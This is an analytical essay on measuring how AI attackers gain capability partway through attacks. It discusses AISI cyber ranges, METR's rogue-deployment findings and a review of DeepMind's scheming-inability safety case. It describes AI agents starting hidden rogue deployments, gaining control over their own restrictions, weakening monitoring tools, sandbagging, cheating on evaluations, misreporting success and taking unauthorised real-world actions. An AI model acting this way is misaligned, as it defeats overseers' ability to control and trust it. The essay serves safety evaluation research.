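AISI has also built simulated company networks for testing complete attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system, and it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part.

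A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing all 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

An agent in these exercises keeps what it finds, so a password from an early step is still available later. The results therefore reflect gains made partway, but the number of completed steps doesn't measure how much any gain contributed or explain why an agent failed. GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a stall could come from too little hacking ability or from an inability to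 sustain a long plan. The agent could also have missed something useful several steps earlier.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing power testers allow. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours.

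These results come closest to providing a number that a dynamic model needs, because an attacker can gain computing power during an attack. Suppose an agent starts with enough computing power for 2.5 million tokens and captures machines that can process 50 million. AISI's figures suggest how much harder a task it could then attempt. They don't show whether it could capture those machines, since the testers provided the whole budget at the start. The agent would also have to run on those machines, and a commercial model can't do that without its weights.

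The simulated networks are easier than real ones because the agent starts with access and nobody defends the network. An agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, so the results are weak evidence of how many of its gains it could keep if defenders responded. In April, AISI said it planned to add active defenders, but in late November its *Blog* had no post with results from such exercises.

### Starting a rogue deployment and growing one

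A company that discovers a rogue AI agent can investigate it and shut it down. METR considered this in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

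Starting is easier partly because an agent inherits a lot from the employee who uses it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who discussed the full report, explains that an agent could get about as much computing power as the employee could, which at Anthropic is enough to run roughly one copy of a leading model. That access is part of the agent's starting profile.

To grow, an agent would have to obtain more computing power, spread to other machines and stay hidden, all without a serious mistake. The risk of discovery adds up each day, so an agent that could always start a deployment might still rarely keep one running for long.

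As in the small model of an attacker's resources, an agent's capability grows only if it gains more than it loses. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, if it took enough actions to achieve anything important. Wiblin adds that the company could then undo most of what the model did. An agent could therefore pass a test of whether it can start a deployment, yet be back at its starting profile a week later.

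In one direct test of gains, Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000 and four days of internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. In METR's 2024 model of rogue replication, agents pay for more copies with the money they earn, so an agent with these results would have no earnings to spend on copies. But four attempts are few, and an agent that steals computing power may not need money.

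METR based its conclusions on benchmarks, open-ended tasks, company records and the exercise at Anthropic. It did not measure how fast a rogue deployment grows. Its conclusion about growth is a judgement about a whole chain of steps, supported by evidence that agents were poor at some of them, such as planning and stealth. That conclusion also describes the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

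### Evidence that something carries over

AISI has seen AI agents benefit from what another agent left behind. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). One agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

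In this case, a gain passed from one agent to another by accident. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the later agents benefited. The case also shows that repeated runs aren't necessarily independent. If the tenth agent can use what the first nine left behind, testers should treat all ten as a single attacker whose capability grows.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes PentestGPT v2, a system for authorised security testing that stores the passwords and keys it finds. It took over four of the five machines in a test network. Earlier systems took over two at most, because they got a foothold and then failed to get further. But PentestGPT v2 also chooses which routes to explore differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much storing passwords and keys helped.

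*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly against the same target, with and without memory of earlier runs. This would isolate the value of remembering a previous attack, but would not separate the steps within a single attack.

The best measurement of carry-over comes from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six AI models on ordinary office tasks, such as adding an event to a calendar. Some agents had already completed a similar task and others had not. In some cases, the researchers changed how the software worked between the two tasks without telling the agent.

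| Experience before the final task | Success when the instructions were incomplete |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| A similar task, with the software unchanged | 100% |
| A similar task, before the software changed | 23% |

Experience raised agents' success rate by 37 percentage points when the written instructions left something out. When the instructions were complete, agents without experience already succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, so experience could add at most 12 percentage points. An attacker may likewise gain less from a step if it could easily have learned the same thing elsewhere.

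After the change, experience made the agents perform worse. They repeated what had worked before, usually without checking, and nearly always reported success when they had failed. A defender might be able to exploit this by changing a system after a break-in. This is also a problem for upper-bound profiles, which are safe only if extra capability never makes a step harder. An evaluator who gave an agent every note it could collect might underestimate an agent that started without them.

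### An experiment that would measure the gain

None of the hacking studies above isolates how much completing one step improves an agent's chance at a later one. An experiment like Xu and colleagues' could do so in an isolated test network. The agent would first complete step A, which provides a password that is useful but not essential at step C. Researchers would save the agent's notes, then start many copies of the same model at step C with different things from step A:

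| What the agent has at the start of C | What a comparison with the first row measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing from A | |
| The password only | The value of the password |
| Its notes, with the password removed | The value of what it learned |
| The password and its notes | The value of both together |
| Notes from an unrelated task of the same length | The effect of having any earlier notes |

Every copy would get the same network access and token budget at C, so extra computing power could not explain the results. The copies would also have identical weights, which avoids a problem with records of human attackers, where those who complete A may have been more skilled from the start.

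The results could be used directly in a dynamic model. Suppose agents succeed at C 20% of the time with nothing from A and 40% of the time with their notes from A. On the logistic curve from the three-step example, having the notes has the same effect as adding about one point of skill. Repeating the experiment on a second network would show whether the notes help with similar steps elsewhere or only against the original target.

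Ten attempts per condition, the number AISI used for Mythos Preview, would be far too few, because a difference between two successes in one condition and four in another could easily be luck. Researchers would need about 80 attempts per condition, or 400 across the five conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40% at the usual 5% threshold. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so the computing would cost about $34,000 even if every attempt used all 100 million tokens.

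Giving agents the password shows how much it helps them, but not whether they would find it or realise it was useful. Another group of agents should therefore start at A and continue to C on their own. If they complete A half the time, and agents with nothing from A succeed at C 20% of the time, a static tree predicts that 10% will complete both steps. If 20% do, the tree's prediction was half the actual rate. Reviewers would have to check how the agents succeeded, because AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An agent that cheats at A may reach C with something the researchers didn't intend it to have.

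Testing gains in money and computing power requires a longer experiment, because these resources can keep growing. Researchers could give agents different starting amounts in a simulated economy, have defenders remove some of what the agents gain, and record their holdings each week. If holdings shrink for agents that start with little but grow for agents that start with more, there is a threshold between those starting amounts, which a test with only one starting amount would not reveal.

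## What a failed test of an AI system shows under each model

When an AI system fails a test, its developer may want to conclude that the system can't cause a particular harm. This inability argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires a certain step.
2. The step requires a certain capability.
3. The system lacked that capability when the developer tested it.
4. The system will still lack that capability when it reaches the step.

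The last of these is the persistence premise. Without it, the argument shows only that the system could not have taken the step on the day of the test.

The burglar with the crowbar would fail if a guard made him try the study door first, but that would not make the study safe, because he could fetch the drill from the garage.

The persistence premise always holds in a static model, so the analyst doesn't have to state it or give evidence for it. In an attack tree with a starting profile, for example, the analyst records once that the burglar has no drill, and that value applies to every step. In a dynamic model, the analyst has to defend the premise by showing that nothing the attacker could do first would provide the missing capability.

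In the three-step example, suppose an evaluator gives an AI system with skill 1 twenty tries at step C, each from a fresh start. The system has a 4.7% chance of success on each try, so there is a 38% chance that it fails all twenty. The evaluator might then report that the system can't do C. But if two earlier successes raise its skill to 3, its chance at C is 27%, and it would fail twenty times in a row only about once in 500. The test result fairly describes the system at the start of the attack but underestimates its ability by the time it reaches C.

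Running too few attempts is a separate problem. Fifty failures in fifty attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 6%. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible rates, but if each one starts afresh, they provide no further evidence for persistence.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs covered the model's use inside the company, and they concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

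Google DeepMind restated the argument in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. To cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model would need basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out and use relevant details of its setting. It would also need to match the most skilled people at stealth, the ability to get around oversight, because in DeepMind's view ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such damage.

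The researchers wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, the task requires a long answer, but the agent's settings allow only short ones. The agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In one stealth test, the agent handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it.

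The argument fits the four premises closely:

| Premise | DeepMind's version | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires a step | Severe harm by scheming requires sabotage of code, research or decisions | Threat modelling |
| The step requires a capability | Sabotage requires basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth | Earlier research; comparison with human employees |
| The system lacked it when tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests | Sixteen tests |
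| The system will still lack it | The result also covers immediate successors within four months | An informal time limit |

Since the harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one is safe. If an evaluator is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two are independent, the evaluator can be 98% sure that it lacks at least one. But if there is a 15% chance that the model will come across information that makes up for both weaknesses, the evaluator can be at most 85% sure that it is safe.

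DeepMind's researchers themselves listed many weaknesses of the argument. AI systems might act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm, or get less supervision than employees do. The tests might be too narrow, and better supporting software might later improve the results.

Google DeepMind also uses the inability argument as a general rule. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed critical capability levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need along the main foreseeable pathways to severe harm.

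Whether this rule accounts for what an attacker gains partway through an attack depends on how much of each pathway the company has foreseen. An analyst who knows about the garage will see that a burglar needs only a crowbar to get into the study. Without that knowledge, the analyst would set the minimum at a drill and wrongly place a burglar with a crowbar below the level.

### An outside review of the argument

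*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other, then divided the work of checking its logic, weighing its evidence and looking for pathways to harm. They tried to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

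The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had published it as exploratory research. The gaps they found are much more serious if a deployment depended on it. In its November 2025 report, DeepMind describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit risk acceptance criteria for it.

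Some of the objections don't concern persistence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that severe harm requires stealth. Faulty software has caused serious harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

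Of the two cases, only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were also accidents. They show that ordinary checks can miss a single very damaging change, but an AI system with a particular goal would have to find a change that advanced that goal, and might need several.

### A pathway that begins with accumulation

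One of the reviewers' pathways is a dynamic threat model. It begins with a stage they call "capability accumulation", in which an AI system picks up information about its surroundings while doing its normal work. In outline, the stages are:

| Stage | What the system gains | Part of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Facts about the company's systems | Knowledge |
| Further actions inside those systems | A more privileged position | Access |
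| Reaching the systems that run or restrict it | Control over some of its own restrictions, or a copy outside the company | Access and resources |
| Severe harm | | |

The system's skill stays the same throughout. DeepMind's definition of situational awareness includes both discovering details of the setting, which depends mostly on skill, and using them. A system that is bad at discovering these details may still be able to use them if they appear in its instructions or notes. The tests could therefore measure the system's skill correctly even if the deployed system gets the knowledge another way.

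Barrett and colleagues argue that the setting can also supply part of the stealth, so a model might need less of both abilities than DeepMind assumed. An evaluator could call this a failure of persistence, since the system gains something before the critical step, or could say that the step only ever required the details, not the ability to discover them. Under either description, the tests measured something the system might not need.

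In another of the reviewers' pathways, a current AI system weakens the tools that a company uses to test and monitor AI, so a more capable successor faces weaker safeguards. In the three-step example, this would be like lowering the difficulty of C from 4 to 2 for the next attacker, which helps that attacker as much as two extra points of skill. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that sabotage of AI research could compound.

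The reviewers thought the plausibility of deliberate weakening was low to moderate but rising, and that the harm might take months or years to appear. They also described a version with no bad intentions, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding their own safety tools. They considered this highly plausible unless the company maintains robust oversight.

For the accumulation pathway, the reviewers rated the plausibility of the possible harms from "low" to "medium-high", based on group discussion rather than experiments. The review therefore shows that DeepMind had not adequately defended the persistence premise, but not that the premise was false for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

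### Testing a model apart from its memory

Barrett and colleagues divided a deployed AI system into eleven components, including its memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. They concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model.

The reviewers' objection that the model lacked tools is slightly unfair, since by their own account most of the situational awareness tests used an agent that could work on a computer and change its files. Their objection to the missing memory is stronger, because the tests mostly took place in a single session and so could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of work. Nine of the eleven awareness tests also required much the same insight, that the agent had to change a settings file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

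They then asked how much more likely the failures would be if the model lacked a capability than if it had it. They judged the failures to be moderate evidence that the model couldn't reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. They gave no numbers because these would have been highly subjective.

A failed test can be weak evidence that a deployed system will lack a capability if the test leaves out the memory the system will accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator is initially 50% sure the system will lack the capability, and that a system without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If the test begins with an empty memory, a system that gets the capability from accumulated memory might also fail 80% of the time. A failure then raises the evaluator's confidence to only 54%. If the test includes the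 accumulated memory, and a system with the capability would then fail only 20% of the time, a failure raises confidence to 83%.

### How long the result lasts

DeepMind expected its safety case to cover immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria. They also point out that AI developers are trying to build the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Understanding where it is working and being able to plan both make an agent more useful.

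The inability lasted longer than four months on Google DeepMind's tests. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases, but clearly better on two of the awareness challenges. These results are some evidence that the original time limit was reasonable, but they come from the same tests that the reviewers considered too narrow.

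An expiry date mainly protects against better models. The accumulation pathway needs only one model and one deployment, and it could finish within the four months. A model could also remain in use for years without gaining anything important.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance what would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or a wider deployment. Under a dynamic threat model, a company could also reassess an agent because of what it has gained while running, such as new passwords, a much larger computing budget or the ability to keep its notes for longer.

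DeepMind no longer plans to rely on inability alone once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness. The 2026 version of its framework adds a "tracked" level for these abilities. The company will periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model that reaches this level, and may consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's capabilities. Below the tracked level, the general rule still applies, so the persistence premise still matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks.

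### Testing with tools, memory and a large budget

Evaluators can make a failed test more informative by giving the system everything it is likely to have in real use. Google DeepMind says it tries to add suitable supporting software and computing power to its tests, so that it assesses the systems people will probably build with a model, not just the model itself.

Giving the system extra material in a test helps most with gains that come from outside the attack, such as better software. It helps less with gains from the attack itself, because testers have to predict what the system will have by the time it reaches the difficult step. That prediction can greatly affect the result, since a larger token budget let the best models complete much longer tasks in AISI's hacking tests. Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience made agents do worse, so an evaluator should also test the system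 without the extra material.

Giving a system full equipment doesn't help if it deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind took no measures against this, and that its results are therefore a lower limit on what the model could do. A sandbagging system would already have the capability, so the failed test would understate what it can do now as well as what it could do later.

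### Safety margins and repeated tests

A developer can also act before a system becomes dangerous. DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. It allows a safety margin for uncertainty about its threat models and tests. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it takes the precautions for that level.

A margin has to cover every kind of improvement combined. Suppose a system in the three-step example becomes dangerous if it reaches step C with skill 3, and the developer takes precautions for any system that tests at skill 1 or above, which leaves a margin of two points. If successes at A and B can add two points, the margin is just large enough. But if the developer also expects the next model to be one point better, and won't test that model separately, the margin is one point too small.

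To choose the right margin, the developer therefore has to estimate how much the system could gain along the pathway, as with an upper-bound profile.

Repeated testing limits how much an attacker's resources can grow between tests. Delaney and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In three months, an attacker's resources would grow by 16% at a net rate of 5% a month, but would almost quadruple at 58% a month, the rate implied by the dates in *Rogue Replication Timeline*. A 20% margin would cover the growth at the lower rate but would be far too small at the higher one.

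A fixed schedule can also miss a new model. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

Repeated tests won't detect what a running agent has gained if testers use a fresh copy of the system each time, because the fresh copy lacks the agent's current memory and permissions. To check what the agent can do now, testers would have to copy it into an isolated environment with that memory and recreate its permissions there.

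### Starting the test partway

Evaluators can test the persistence premise more directly by starting the system at the difficult step, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section, but giving it everything it could have gained earlier. They can use the reachability procedure to list those gains, such as a password, $5,000 and control of three extra machines.

If the system still fails when it starts with the gains from earlier steps, the evaluator has good evidence that those gains would not have let it succeed. This supports an inability argument much more strongly than a failure from a fresh start does. If the system succeeds, the evaluator must still find out how likely it is to obtain those gains itself. For example, if it succeeds in 27% of attempts that begin at step C, and separate tests show that it completes both A and B 25% of the time, its chance of completing the whole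 attack is about 7%.

Starting partway also makes rare successes easier to study. If one run in a hundred reaches the last step, an evaluator needs about 10,000 full runs to get 100 attempts at that step. Starting at the last step takes only 100 runs, but the evaluator learns nothing about the earlier steps.

The method has several limits:

- The evaluator can grant only the gains that someone listed.
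- Passwords, money, notes and machines are easy to grant, but skill is not. The evaluator could train the system on the earlier steps or substitute a more capable model, but either might differ from what the system would learn during an attack.
- Granting everything may confuse the system or hide a combination that works better, and there are usually too many combinations to try them all.
- Notes that someone else wrote may be less useful to the system than notes it made itself.

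DeepMind's single-stage hacking tests come close to this method, because each one gives the model what an attacker would have obtained in earlier stages. Gemini 3 Pro passed nearly all the hard tests but completed no full attacks. DeepMind could hardly argue from these results that the model lacked the skill for each bottleneck, though it could still argue that the model could not link the stages.

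A model that cannot link stages on its own may be able to do so with a person's help. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex tasks with many steps. DeepMind's experts agreed, and added that the model could not yet reliably complete such tasks from start to finish without intervention. An attacker using the model as a tool could intervene whenever it got stuck.

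### What each result supports

The same test result can support different conclusions, depending on the threat model. Here, a partial success means the system gains something useful in a longer test but doesn't reach the goal.

| Threat model | Failed test of one step | Passed test of one step | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree with a starting profile | Rules out attacks that need this step, but not those on other branches | Keeps those attacks possible if the system can also do the other steps they need | Counts as a failure, unless the gain is itself a step in the tree |
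| Kill chain | Breaks the chain for this attempt | Lets the system move to the next phase, but shows nothing about that phase | Shows how far the system got, but not how the gain would help next time |
| State-based model | Rules out the step in the tested state only; the evaluator must check other states the system could reach | Shows that the step works in this state, and adds whatever the step provides | Gives a new state from which to work out what is possible |
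| System dynamics | Slightly lowers the estimated rate of gain | Slightly raises the estimated rate of gain | Supports growth only if average gains exceed average losses |

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network, finds an administrator's password and then fails to reach the database. An analyst using a kill chain would conclude that the attack stopped at the last phase. An analyst using a state-based model would ask what else the password gives access to, and might find an easier route to the database or to a more damaging target.

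A pass-or-fail test can miss the difference between agents that matters most in a system dynamics model. In a model like METR's of rogue replication, an agent that earns slightly less than it costs to run and one that earns slightly more would both pass a test of earning money, but only the second could keep paying for more copies.

Pass marks can also make a weak ability look like no ability. When Barrett and colleagues first read the safety case, they noted that it assumed a model either could or couldn't scheme, although in practice the ability might be partial. They did not develop the point. A pass mark turns a 4.7% chance at step C into zero, so the evaluator has no reason to ask what would happen if the chance rose a little.

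### Treating every gain as the start of a catastrophe

Analysts who use dynamic models can make the opposite mistake by reading too much into the first stage of the reviewers' accumulation pathway. This stage happens in ordinary, harmless deployments, because almost every useful AI agent gains something as it works, if only by reading a file or learning how a team names its folders. Observing it therefore provides almost no evidence that the later stages will follow.

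The reachability procedure makes this mistake easy, because it lists what an attacker could gain but not how likely each gain is. A password that the system would find once in a thousand attempts goes on the same list as one written in its instructions. With enough steps in the model, an analyst can connect nearly any starting point to nearly any harm.

A real gain can also leave the harm very unlikely. Suppose a system has six steps left, with a 10% chance at the next one and a 20% chance at each of the others. If what it has learned raises its chance at the next step to 20%, its chance of completing all six doubles, from about one in 31,000 to one in 16,000. Defenders may also undo the gain.

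If "the system might improve later" is always a sufficient reply, no failed test can support an inability argument. Developers would have no reason to run the tests, and evaluators couldn't distinguish a system that lacks one easily found password from a system that lacks everything. To object fairly, a critic should name the gain, the step that would provide it and the later step it would help, and estimate how much it would help. Evaluators can then check that estimate by starting a test partway through the attack.

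How much doubt a developer has to remove depends on the possible harm. Barrett and colleagues write that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. Showing this at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion attempts with no dangerous successes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide this level of assurance by themselves. Requiring it of every failed test would therefore rule out all inability arguments about severe harm, however good the tests were.

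Developers can instead combine a failed test with other evidence. Delaney and colleagues divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and argue that harm requires all three. Benchmark results are evidence about means, observed misbehaviour is evidence about motive, and permissions and monitoring are evidence about opportunity. Gaining a password gives an agent more opportunity without changing its motive.

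Anthropic (2025) took a similar approach in a pilot report on sabotage risk. It claimed that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but acknowledged that it was not highly confident its tests had fully brought out those abilities. It also claimed that the models lacked consistent dangerous goals, described its monitoring, and examined specific pathways to catastrophe. If a model were better at deception than the tests suggested, Anthropic would still have the monitoring and the evidence about the model's goals, provided the model had not also deceived the people who gathered that evidence.
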